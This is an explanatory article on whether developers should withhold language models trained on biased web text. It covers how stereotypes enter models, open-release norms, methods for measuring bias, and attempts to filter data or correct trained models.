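# Withholding trained language models because of biased training data

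## What it means to withhold a language model, and why it is disputed

On 14 February 2019, the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a given piece of text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version to the public, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Concern about bias raises a dilemma that other groups have since faced. A model trained on text from the web learns the prejudices of the people who wrote it, and a group that publishes the model passes them on to everyone who builds on it. But if the group withholds the model, other researchers cannot check the group's results or find out how prejudiced the model is.

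A group that withholds a language model usually still describes it in a paper and reports its test scores, but does not release the model itself, or the parts that someone else would need to run or rebuild it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, among the fully closed systems, although the public knew that it existed.

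### How prejudice gets into a model

A language model is a mathematical function that assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about a bad student who "used to skip" something. The model gives "class" a high probability as the missing word, "rope" a low one and "clamoring" almost none.

The model learns these probabilities from text. Training starts with roughly random numbers, called weights, and runs through an enormous body of text. At each position, the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the word the writer actually used more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. OpenAI trained GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights this way on 40 gigabytes of text from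 8 million web pages.

Language models learn stereotypes through the same arithmetic. The average of −log *p* is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a phrase about a nurse is followed by "she" nine times and by "he" once, training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.9 for "she" and 0.1 for "he". The formula does not distinguish between rules of grammar, facts about the world and prejudices that many writers share. Developers mostly use web-scraped data, which is text that a program collects from web pages with little or no human selection, so the training text includes these prejudices. Prejudice and stereotypes in training text are usually called dataset bias, a term that also includes unequal coverage of different groups.

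In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave a medium-sized GPT-2 the words "The man worked as", and the model added "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart". After "The woman worked as", it added "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". One pair of sentences proves little, because the model samples words according to their probabilities and a second try would give different ones. Sheng and colleagues therefore also drew 500 samples for each group and each type of prompt. The text was more negative about women than about men when the prompts concerned jobs, but more negative about men when they concerned reputation ("was known for"), so the direction of a bias can depend on the prompt.

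Many of these associations are milder and appear in unexpected places. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) measured the odds of four models choosing "She" over "He" as the next word after a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." They compared these with the odds after "Someone was walking down the street." and did the same for 124 shops, sports, occupations and other things that carry a gender stereotype. Mentioning the stereotyped thing moved the log-odds towards the stereotype by 0.66 on average, which in natural logarithms is nearly a doubling of the odds. The shift was not much larger, at 0.81, when the person shopped in the store or otherwise engaged with the stereotyped thing.

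*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the association comes from the training text. This was possible because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, had published both the OLMo model and Dolma, the text it was trained on. The researchers took 220 occupations, sampled 100,000 documents for each, and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Female words were more frequent than male words for only 28 occupations, and the text underrepresented women relative to the American workforce. The researchers then had OLMo models write more than three million passages about the same occupations. The output followed the proportions in the text but underrepresented women slightly more.

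The scraped text does not fully explain what a model writes. After the first round of training, developers train the model further on sample answers and ratings, in stages known as post-training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a later model, OLMo 3, through these stages by asking it for stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds that the model would make the worker a woman rose at every stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and finally 3.14 times their starting value. The sample answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a surplus to account for the change. The earlier ranking of jobs persisted, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women. A group that attributes everything its finished chatbot writes to web text may therefore be partly wrong.

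### Weights, code and data

A developer can publish the weights, the code and the training data separately, and each of them tells an outsider something different about bias.

The weights are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model, examine its internal workings and alter it, for instance by training it a little further on new text. Chen and colleagues needed the exact probabilities of "She" and "He", and got them from models whose weights anyone may download. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Gadhia and colleagues could distinguish the stages of OLMo 3 only because Ai2 had released a checkpoint after each one.

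The code consists of the programs that prepare the text and train the model. It can introduce bias because it includes the filter that selects the training text. For GPT-2, OpenAI used only web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. OpenAI intended this as a test of quality, but it also let the tastes of one website's users shape the training text.

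The training data is the text itself, and Thaler and colleagues could not have done their count without it. OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full GPT-2. When people argue about withholding a model, they mostly mean the weights, because much of the text is already on the public web and the weights let people generate new text that repeats its prejudices.

### Why a release is permanent

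A group that publishes a model's weights loses control of them as soon as someone downloads a copy. It can take the page down, but it cannot delete existing copies, and anyone who has one can share it or switch off any filter that came with it. If the group later discovers a worse prejudice and releases a corrected version, the old version stays in circulation.

With hosted access, people send text to the developer's servers and get text back, while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can then add a filter, replace the model, cut off a user or close the service at any time. Gated access falls between hosting and open release: the developer gives the weights only to people who apply or accept conditions. Solaiman regards this as a useful but unreliable barrier, because the developer cannot see whether an approved user sends the files to a colleague. Hosted weights can also leak.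 In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days.

A group that withholds a model can still publish it later, but publication is permanent, which favours waiting when the group is unsure. The case for waiting is weaker if others can train a similar model in the meantime, and OpenAI conceded in its announcement that some researchers could. It expected to gain time for discussion and claimed little more. Delay also keeps the model from people who would have studied it. Hosted access is only a partial remedy, because a developer who can change the model at will may replace the version behind a published finding before anyone tries to repeat it.

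### The norm of open release

The expectation that researchers will publish their models comes partly from science, where researchers put little trust in results that nobody else can check, and partly from free software. In the GNU Manifesto of 1985, the programmer Richard Stallman argued that people should be free to copy and change the programs they use. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, explains in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that the earlier definition turned those principles into a test for software licences. Machine learning researchers adopted the same habit of openness. In Solaiman's chronology of systems that generate text, images and sound, openness prevails until GPT-2, after which large companies move towards closed or limited release.

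OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model annoyed people who had no quarrel with the model itself. Among the reactions that Packt Hub collected, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of doing the opposite of open and of thwarting reproducibility. Another researcher, Mark Riedl, called it good work but objected that keeping the model back prevented replication. Reproduction means getting a paper's results again with the original weights, code and data, which OpenAI had made impossible for the full model. Replication means testing the finding again with a newly built model or new data, which anyone with enough computing power could still do, though it was harder without the code. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can only progress sustainably if researchers consider the impact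 and misuse of what they release.

For ordinary software, openness means publishing the source code. It was much less clear what a model developer would have to publish, and in October 2024 the Open Source Initiative tried to settle the question with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must say where to find any data that others can obtain, but need only describe data it cannot lawfully share.

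An open-weight model meets a lower standard: anyone may download the weights, whether or not the data and training code are public. The Initiative's volunteers tested a number of models against the definition. OLMo passed, as did Pythia from the research collective EleutherAI and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although people could download both. For someone who wants to study bias, the difference looks like this:

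| What the developer offers | What an outsider can find out about bias |
|---|---|
| Hosted access only | How the model responds to the prompts that the outsider sends |
| Open-weight release | Also the probabilities behind each word, and how the bias changes with further training |
| Open-source release (2024 definition) | Also how the developer chose and filtered the text; the source of a particular association only if the text itself is available |

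The last row relates to the main complaint about the definition, which is that it does not require open training data. FOSS Force (2025), a news site on free software, reported that critics were still raising this objection a year after the definition was published. The Initiative replies that such a requirement would shut out fields like medicine, and that a detailed description lets users understand the biases in data that a developer cannot share. On bias, the critics have the stronger argument. A description can show that a corpus relies heavily on one website or country, but Thaler and colleagues had to search the actual sentences to learn that 28 of 220 occupations leaned female.

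Few developers meet even the definition's requirements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the required data information. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), the organisation has held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, but version 1.0 was still the current text in November 2026. The definition offers no guidance on when a model is too biased to publish, because the Initiative treats responsible release as a separate issue. It also requires that people be free to use a model for any purpose, so a licence that forbids discriminatory uses does not meet it.

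### Bias and the other reasons for keeping a model back

Developers who withhold a model often give several reasons together, as OpenAI did, so it takes care to tell which one was decisive. Deliberate misuse is the reason most easily confused with bias. Misuse requires someone who intends harm, such as a propagandist who wants to generate fake reviews, but bias can cause harm even when the user means well. A user who asks for a story may get one that demeans or stereotypes a group, which researchers call representational harm. If an employer uses the same model to sort job applications, some groups may get fewer interviews, which is called allocational harm.

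Privacy and copyright objections mainly concern the training data. Scraped text contains personal details and other people's work, and a right to train on it may not include a right to redistribute it. European copyright law permits training without permitting redistribution, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Companies also have a commercial motive to keep their weights and methods secret, however fair the model is. Dangerous capabilities, such as skilled help with breaking into computer systems, grow as models become more competent, whereas even a weak model can be heavily biased. Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent, privacy, competition and misuse as reasons developers withhold parts of a system. The paper discusses bias elsewhere, as a harm that careless release can spread and that becomes more likely when too few people have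 a say in how a system develops.

Sheng and colleagues found prejudice in 500 samples per group from the small GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day. Bias alone therefore cannot explain why OpenAI released one size and withheld another. The larger model wrote more convincing text, and the dangers that OpenAI listed (misleading news, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, spam) all depend on someone using convincing text to deceive or abuse.

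Developers rarely withhold a model because of bias alone. Most groups that find prejudice in a model still publish the model with a warning, often in a model card, a short public document that describes the model's data, intended uses, test results and known faults.

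## Measuring the bias and trying to remove it

A group that publishes a biased model with a warning needs to measure the bias to know what to warn people about, and a group that withholds one should measure it to show how bad the problem is. Measuring bias takes five steps: choosing the harm and the groups to study, writing prompts, sampling the model's output, judging the samples, and calculating how uncertain the result is. A different choice at any one step can make the measured bias several times larger or smaller.

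### Choosing the harm

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) found in *Language (Technology) is Power* that researchers have often neglected the first step. They read 146 papers about bias in language technology, all from before May 2020, and compared the harm each paper gave as its reason for studying bias with the harm its method could detect. About 16% gave only a vague reason or none. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harm, such as unfair hiring, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some of the others measured stereotypes in text and assumed that unfair decisions would follow.

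Even the label "racial bias" covered different problems. Some researchers used it for models that associated African American names with unpleasant words, and others used it for detectors of offensive language that gave higher scores to tweets in African-American English. The first problem is prejudice about a group and the second penalises people for how they write, so a developer could fix either without improving the other. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Anyone who withholds a model because of bias should tell readers the same things, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the test results support the decision.

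Some recent work focuses on the harm that bias could cause. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, weighted the results of eight models by how severe the harm would be in the setting where people use them, and found that success on earlier tests did not mean a model was ready for use. Aoshima and Akiyama (2026), in *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?*, argue that developers should check before deployment for the stereotypes most likely to lead to hostile attitudes or harmful acts. No test can settle how much worse a biased medical decision is than a demeaning story, so both approaches require someone to decide.

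Treating groups differently is not always harmful. If a military draft applies only to men, a model that ignores sex will give wrong answers about it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tests ten models on 16,000 questions to see whether they can tell when a difference between groups matters. Its results suggest that existing ways of reducing bias may make models worse at this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem*, an account of the same work, prompting models to treat everyone alike made the results worse. A developer can therefore make a model fairer by one definition and less fair by another, and has to say which definition the release decision is based on.

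### Writing prompts and judging the output

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten short openings with a gap for the group, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for", and filled the gap with a woman, a man, a Black person, a white person, a gay person or a straight person. The openings are neutral apart from the group's name, so if the model writes worse things about one group than another, the difference comes from the model.

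Sheng and colleagues then needed a way to score the continuations. Programs that rate sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text's language is, were a poor guide. Two popular ones rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The researchers replaced sentiment with what they called regard, meaning how the text makes a reader think of the person or group. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

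Three people rated each of 360 samples, with the group's name masked so that it could not influence them. When the researchers kept only the positive, neutral and negative ratings, agreement on regard was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used 212 of the rated sentences to train a classifier, which could score thousands of new continuations. It matched the human ratings nearly four times in five. The errors matter less if they are spread evenly across the groups, but the final test had only 30 sentences, too few to show whether they were.

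Ten openings also cover very little of what people ask a model to do. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a much larger set, with 1,438 topics and 1,536 group labels. Each prompt comes in four forms (a question and requests for a recommendation, directions and clarification) because the wording of a request strongly affects how a model behaves.

How researchers select prompts matters as much as how many they write. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) used a program to rewrite each prompt up to four times, making it more direct or asking for differences between groups, until a model gave an answer that a checker labelled unsafe. The study kept only the 262 prompts that drew such an answer. Selecting prompts this way is sensible for testing a remedy, because every prompt gives the remedy something to fix, but it cannot show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. A group that cited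 a failure rate from such prompts as a reason to withhold a model would greatly overstate the danger.

### Comparing paired sentences

Another kind of test avoids sampling. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid American crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One sentence describes a discovery as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other sentence in the pair replaces "female" with "male". The set has 1,508 pairs on nine kinds of bias, including race, religion, age and disability.

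Nangia and colleagues tested masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. For each sentence in a pair, they hid the words that both sentences share, one at a time, and added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to the correct words. They never hid the words that name the group, since a common name like John would then score higher than a rarer one like Shaniqua just because it appears more often in the training text. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total, so a model with no preference would score 50%.

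The three models tested scored 60.5% (BERT), 64.1% (RoBERTa) and 67.0% (ALBERT). With 1,508 pairs, sampling error is only about 2.5 percentage points either way. The scores for individual kinds of bias are much less certain. ALBERT's worst score was 81.7% on disability, but that category has only 60 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 89%. BERT scored 61.7% on the same pairs, with an interval of roughly 49% to 73%, which includes the 50% that an unprejudiced model would score.

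Faults in the sentence pairs are a bigger problem than sampling error. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of the pairs by hand for *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* and found only about 3% free of faults. One pair compares a Scottish horse with an American horse, though neither represents a disadvantaged social group. In another, Vince is either poor or rich, "so he had very little money", and any competent model will prefer "poor" because the other version makes no sense. Three similar tests had the same kinds of fault, and even the best of them, WinoGender, had faults in 42% of its items. Nangia and colleagues have since added a note to the code page of *CrowS-Pairs*, warning that it may not be a good indicator of social bias.

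*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, still credits the paired design of CrowS-Pairs with allowing fine-grained measurement, but notes that short, isolated sentences miss biases that depend on context. According to *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025), a model can pass both CrowS-Pairs and the similar StereoSet and still be biased in ways that they do not cover. A good score on such a test is therefore not enough to justify releasing a model, though a bad one is a reason to look further.

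### Testing decisions

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to allocational harm. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) varied the names and extracurricular activities on artificial résumés and had ten models match the résumés with job advertisements. It also tested changes unrelated to demographics, which is a useful control because a model that reorders candidates after any trivial edit is unreliable but not necessarily prejudiced.

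A model may also choose the same candidate every time and still treat groups differently. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models justify an identical decision in different ways depending on who it concerns. Ai2's *FairStress*, published in October 2026, tests how firmly a model holds to its decision. It has 300 scenarios in 29 areas of life, each with two candidates, such as engineers applying for a job or patients who need the last dose of a scarce drug. In some scenarios one candidate is clearly stronger, and in others there is no right answer. The researchers vary each candidate's group and how explicitly the prompt indicates it, from a suggestive name to a direct label.

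They then pressure the model with added arguments, such as a claim that a senior leader has privately recommended the weaker candidate. Each argument has a matching version in favour of the other candidate, so any difference in its effect must come from the candidates' identities. The combinations produce more than 13 million test cases, and Ai2 offers a selection of 50,000 for people with less computing power.

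When the prompts contained no demographic information, the models behaved almost identically across versions. Their behaviour became less even as the identities became more explicit, and the same argument could be more persuasive when it favoured one group than another. A test that recorded only the models' first choice would have missed this difference in persuasion. The results were similar for models from several developers, including Ai2's own.

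Ai2 defines fairness here as applying the same criteria, with the same firmness, whoever benefits. It acknowledges that someone who thinks past discrimination should count in a minority candidate's favour would score the answers differently. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) goes further and proposes judging models by whether they keep to a position in discussion and how receptive they are to someone else's. In experiments with eight open-weight models, these measures gave stable results across three sets of questions. Such tests are closer to how people use a finished chatbot, but they are less suited to a model that can only continue a text. A group still has to read that kind of model's output.

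### A worked example: 1.2%, or anything from 0.4% to 3.0%

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes such a model. Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, trained several language models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, when a great deal of antisemitism appeared in print. Paired sentences written by Americans in 2020 are no use for testing a model that writes only pre-1918 Polish, so Kocur designed a test for it.

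Kocur prompted the largest model, which has 349 million weights, with openings from documents that were not in its training data and that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur credits the design to Sheng and colleagues, but they named a group in every prompt, so their method shows what a model writes about a group that has already been mentioned. Kocur's method measures how often prejudice appears without that cue.

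The model wrote 2,577 continuations. A program with a list of words picked out the 320 that referred to a group, and Kocur read 32 of these in random order against a written definition of prejudice, judging 3 of them prejudiced. The rate for all continuations follows in three steps:

1. The share that names a group is 320 ÷ 2,577 = 12.42%.
2. The share of those that is prejudiced is 3 ÷ 32 = 9.4%.
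3. The share of all continuations that is prejudiced is 12.42% × 9.4% ≈ 1.2%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the second step, because 32 passages are so few. The usual textbook formula for a 95% range, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −0.7% to 19.5% for 3 out of 32, and a negative rate is impossible. Wilson's formula works better for small counts:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

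With *p* = 0.094, *n* = 32 and *z* = 1.96, the formula gives 3.2% to 24.2%. Multiplying both ends by 12.42% gives a range of about 0.4% to 3.0% of all continuations, or 4 to 30 prejudiced passages per thousand.

Even this range holds only if the word list found every prejudiced passage. The list would have missed slurs that weren't on it, and it did not cover contempt for women, which Kocur also reports in the print of the period. The range also applies only to neutral openings. When Kocur began a text with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model with 107 million weights produced the stock figure of a Jewish innkeeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model wrote what looked like a demographic report, with invented figures that contradicted each other. So the 1.2% estimates how often a user would come across prejudice by accident, and doesn't measure how easily someone could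 obtain it on purpose.

### When the judges disagree

Reading continuations is slow, so many groups now leave it to other language models. Kocur tried this by giving five recent models the same written definition and the 301 continuations that an earlier version of the word list had flagged. The strictest model classed 39.9% of them (about 120) as prejudiced, and the most lenient 6.3% (about 19).

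Kocur changed the definition once, to stop the judges from marking cut-off sentences as unclear, but no judge's prejudice rate moved by more than 1.7 percentage points. The judges' disagreement was about what counts as prejudice. Kocur's own reading can't settle which judge was right, because Kocur had read only 27 of the passages the judges rated and found prejudice in just 3 of them. With so few, changing a single verdict would noticeably alter how well a judge seemed to agree with Kocur.

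Suppose a group had decided in advance to publish a model only if less than 2% of its continuations were prejudiced. Over all 2,577 continuations, the lenient judge's verdicts amount to 0.7% and the strict judge's to 4.7%. The group would publish the model with one judge and withhold it with the other, so a release decision based on one score from one judge depends largely on which judge is used. Kocur's own reading would not settle the decision, since its range of 0.4% to 3.0% includes 2%.

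The remedies take little work. If Kocur had read all 320 passages and found the same proportion of prejudice, the range would have narrowed to about 0.8% to 1.7%, which is below the imaginary limit. A group can also report the results of several judges and publish the definition and every verdict, as Kocur did. It can have one judge score both its own model and one that is already public. A strict judge will be strict with both, so the comparison should be more reliable than either score alone. Kocur published the weights with a content warning.

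### Filtering the training text

A group that finds too much bias in a model can try to remove it before deciding whether to withhold the model. It can start with the training text, where the oldest method is to filter with a list of banned words. C4, a large collection of English web pages that Google used to train T5, came from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. Its creators removed every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms.

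In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection with and without this step. The list removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the words and punctuation marks (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a longer page is more likely to include a banned word. The list also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African-American English and text about gay and transgender people. A model trained on the filtered collection therefore has less text from which to learn about the groups that the filter might seem to protect.

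Much of the prejudice remained, because people can express it without using a banned word. Dodge and colleagues gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, 294,000 questions in which it had to choose between people of two ethnicities ("Who was a bad driver?"). Its answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and the least favourable for "Arab". They also counted the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs of the cleaned collection that mentioned each group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the choice of sources affected this bias in a way that a word list could not.

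In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) at the company Cohere tried to filter data by meaning. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. For each page, a language model calculated how probable each statement would be as the next sentence. If the probability was high, the page presumably expressed similar views, and the program deleted it. This removed 3.7% of the data.

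Eleven colleagues then labelled a sample of pages. They judged 9.43% of the pages marked for deletion to be harmful, against 0.66% of the pages to be kept, so the filter did select for harmful text. But 83% of the marked pages were harmless, and another 6% discussed or argued against racism. If the labelled sample resembles the final cut, most of the harmful pages stayed in, because 0.66% of the 96.3% that was kept is more than 9.43% of the 3.7% that was deleted.

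Models trained on the filtered text still produced less toxic output, but they did slightly worse than models trained on unfiltered text on two standard tests of prediction. Ngo and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, an automatic tool that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, and they note that it has demographic biases of its own. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it, which matters if the model will be used for moderation.

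Filters built for the modern web work badly on old books and newspapers. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a modern toxicity classifier on public-domain texts, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It gave higher scores to passages in capital letters and reacted to harmless words like "army". In one set of historical newspapers, a word on the usual lists of banned words always referred to a female dog or another animal. The researchers had Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, rate two million samples for discrimination and violence, and used the ratings to train their own classifier. They propose attaching a warning to mildly offensive passages and having a model rewrite the worst, rather than deleting them. This saves scarce text, but for Kocur it would have defeated the purpose, because a model of pre-1918 Polish is supposed to write as people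 did then.

### Correcting the model after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so around 2020 researchers also looked for ways to correct models that were already trained. The early results were discouraging. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit it.

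In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that the corrections harmed the people they were meant to help. They applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 and measured the effect on its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and by a factor of 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before any correction, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the English typical of white Americans. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to as much as 400.

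The fault came from the examples of toxic text that all four methods used. The labellers were often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistook it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities by name, so the methods steered the model away from the dialect and the names as well as the insults. When Xu and colleagues had people compare the results, the corrected models were less toxic but tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African-American English. This replaces one representational harm with another, because the model demeans a group less often but becomes worse at understanding its members or mentioning them.

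These results come from models that are now very old, and later findings differ. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that filtering out all toxic text may be a mistake. The researchers trained versions of OLMo with a billion weights on the cleaned pages of C4, adding varying amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abuse. They then corrected each version in several ways and used Perspective to rate its output from 0 to 100. The scores below are for prompts about minorities and other groups, and lower is better.

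| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. It was less toxic than the clean model after every correction, and with weak steering its toxicity score was less than half the clean model's. Steering means finding the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifting those numbers away from the toxic side while the model generates text.

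Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more ideas to represent than separate directions for them, so rare ideas have to share. If a model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated things, and steering against toxicity disturbs those too. More examples give toxicity a clearer direction of its own. The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that. Strong steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25, whereas weak steering barely changed it.

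The experiment used one small model and measured toxicity, not stereotyping. A model can assign every nursing job to a woman in polite language, and the experiment did not show that training on more sexist text would make this easier to correct. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a cleaner dataset always makes a better model.

Who controls the correction matters a great deal to a group thinking about release. Steering happens while the model runs, so a developer that offers hosted access can apply it to every answer. Someone who downloads the weights, however, can leave it out and get the model that scored 49.5. The same is true of the method in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025), in which a second model scores the reasoning behind a decision, such as whether to grant bail, and gives biased reasoning less weight. Further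 training changes the weights, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that users can undo much of it by training the model again, sometimes without meaning to.

Arnett and colleagues argue for this reason that developers of open models have to start with the data. By the table's figures, a downloader who strips out every correction is better off with the model trained on clean text (41.4), while a developer who keeps control of the model does better with one trained on some 4chan text. A group that plans to publish weights should therefore test them without its own corrections, because some downloaders will run them that way.

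## Judging whether release would add harm

A group can test its model's bare weights to learn how often the model writes something prejudiced. These tests don't measure how much harm release would do, because that depends on how people would use the model and what they would have used without it. The usual argument for withholding a biased model leaves out those alternatives.

### The argument for withholding

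The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model reproduces the prejudice in its training text.
2. People will use the model where that prejudice hurts someone.
3. The group cannot supervise people who have downloaded the weights.
4. The group cannot take the weights back.
5. Therefore the group should not publish the weights.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case that language models absorb prejudice and that this harms people. Bender and colleagues argue that web text is a skewed sample of what people think. GPT-2's training pages came from links on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Models also keep repeating old views after society's views change, which they call "value-lock".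 For example, the Black Lives Matter movement changed how Wikipedia covered shootings of Black people, but a model trained earlier keeps the older framing until someone retrains it.

The second premise covers both representational and allocational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the distinction to a 2017 paper by Barocas and others, and gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men. The search deprives nobody of a job but affects what people believe about women. According to Bender and colleagues, readers who belong to a stereotyped group may suffer psychological harm, while other readers may pick up the stereotype and then discriminate. Representational harm can therefore lead to allocational harm, though *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out that it is damaging in its own right.

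Allocational harm is more direct when a model helps to sort people. Bender and colleagues consider this especially pernicious because neither the user nor the people being assessed can see the bias. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harms as the real-world effects of what a system does. By that definition, a prejudiced sentence that nobody reads does no representational harm, so the argument depends on its second premise as well as its first.

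Bender and colleagues asked developers to collect only as much text as they could document and to weigh the risks before building a model. They did not conclude that groups should refuse to publish. The premises about supervision and recall come from the debate over open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list both among the distinctive features of open models but also credit these models with substantial benefits.

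The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. All four could be true of a model whose release would reduce harm because people would use it instead of a worse one. The argument also needs the premise that release would do more harm than withholding, and that its benefits would not make up for the extra harm.

### Harm without a bad actor

Most methods for judging a release come from the debate about deliberate misuse. Kapoor and colleagues define an open model's marginal risk as the risk of intentional misuse it adds compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst using their method first identifies the likely attackers and their resources, then looks at existing defences, such as phishing filters.

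Harm from bias may not involve an attacker. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that people increasingly ask general-purpose models to summarise candidates, draft screening criteria and rank applicants. A recruiter who uses a model this way may want to be fair.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) tested how such people respond to biased advice. The University of Washington (2025) reports that 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, with recommendations from a simulated language model. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers controlled how racially biased the recommendations were. Without AI, participants chose evenly across the groups, according to *BiasLab*. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Because the model was simulated, the experiment shows how far people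 follow a biased model but doesn't measure how biased real models are.

Banning malicious users does not prevent the harm that ordinary users cause unintentionally, which grows with the number of those users. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that regulation should cover unintentional harms from AI as well as intentional ones. Unintentional harm is also easier to reduce than deliberate misuse, because a recruiter who wants to be fair has no reason to remove a correction that comes with the model, while a propagandist will remove a safeguard.

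### Prejudice that is already public

Releasing a model can add harm even when the prejudices it repeats are already on the web, so their presence there doesn't refute the first premise. Someone who asks a model for help with a reference letter may get a stereotype without having gone looking for a bigoted forum. Readers can also judge a forum post by its author and setting, which a stereotype in the letter lacks. Bender and colleagues similarly argue that a model can do additional harm by giving people another way to find personal details that may already be online.

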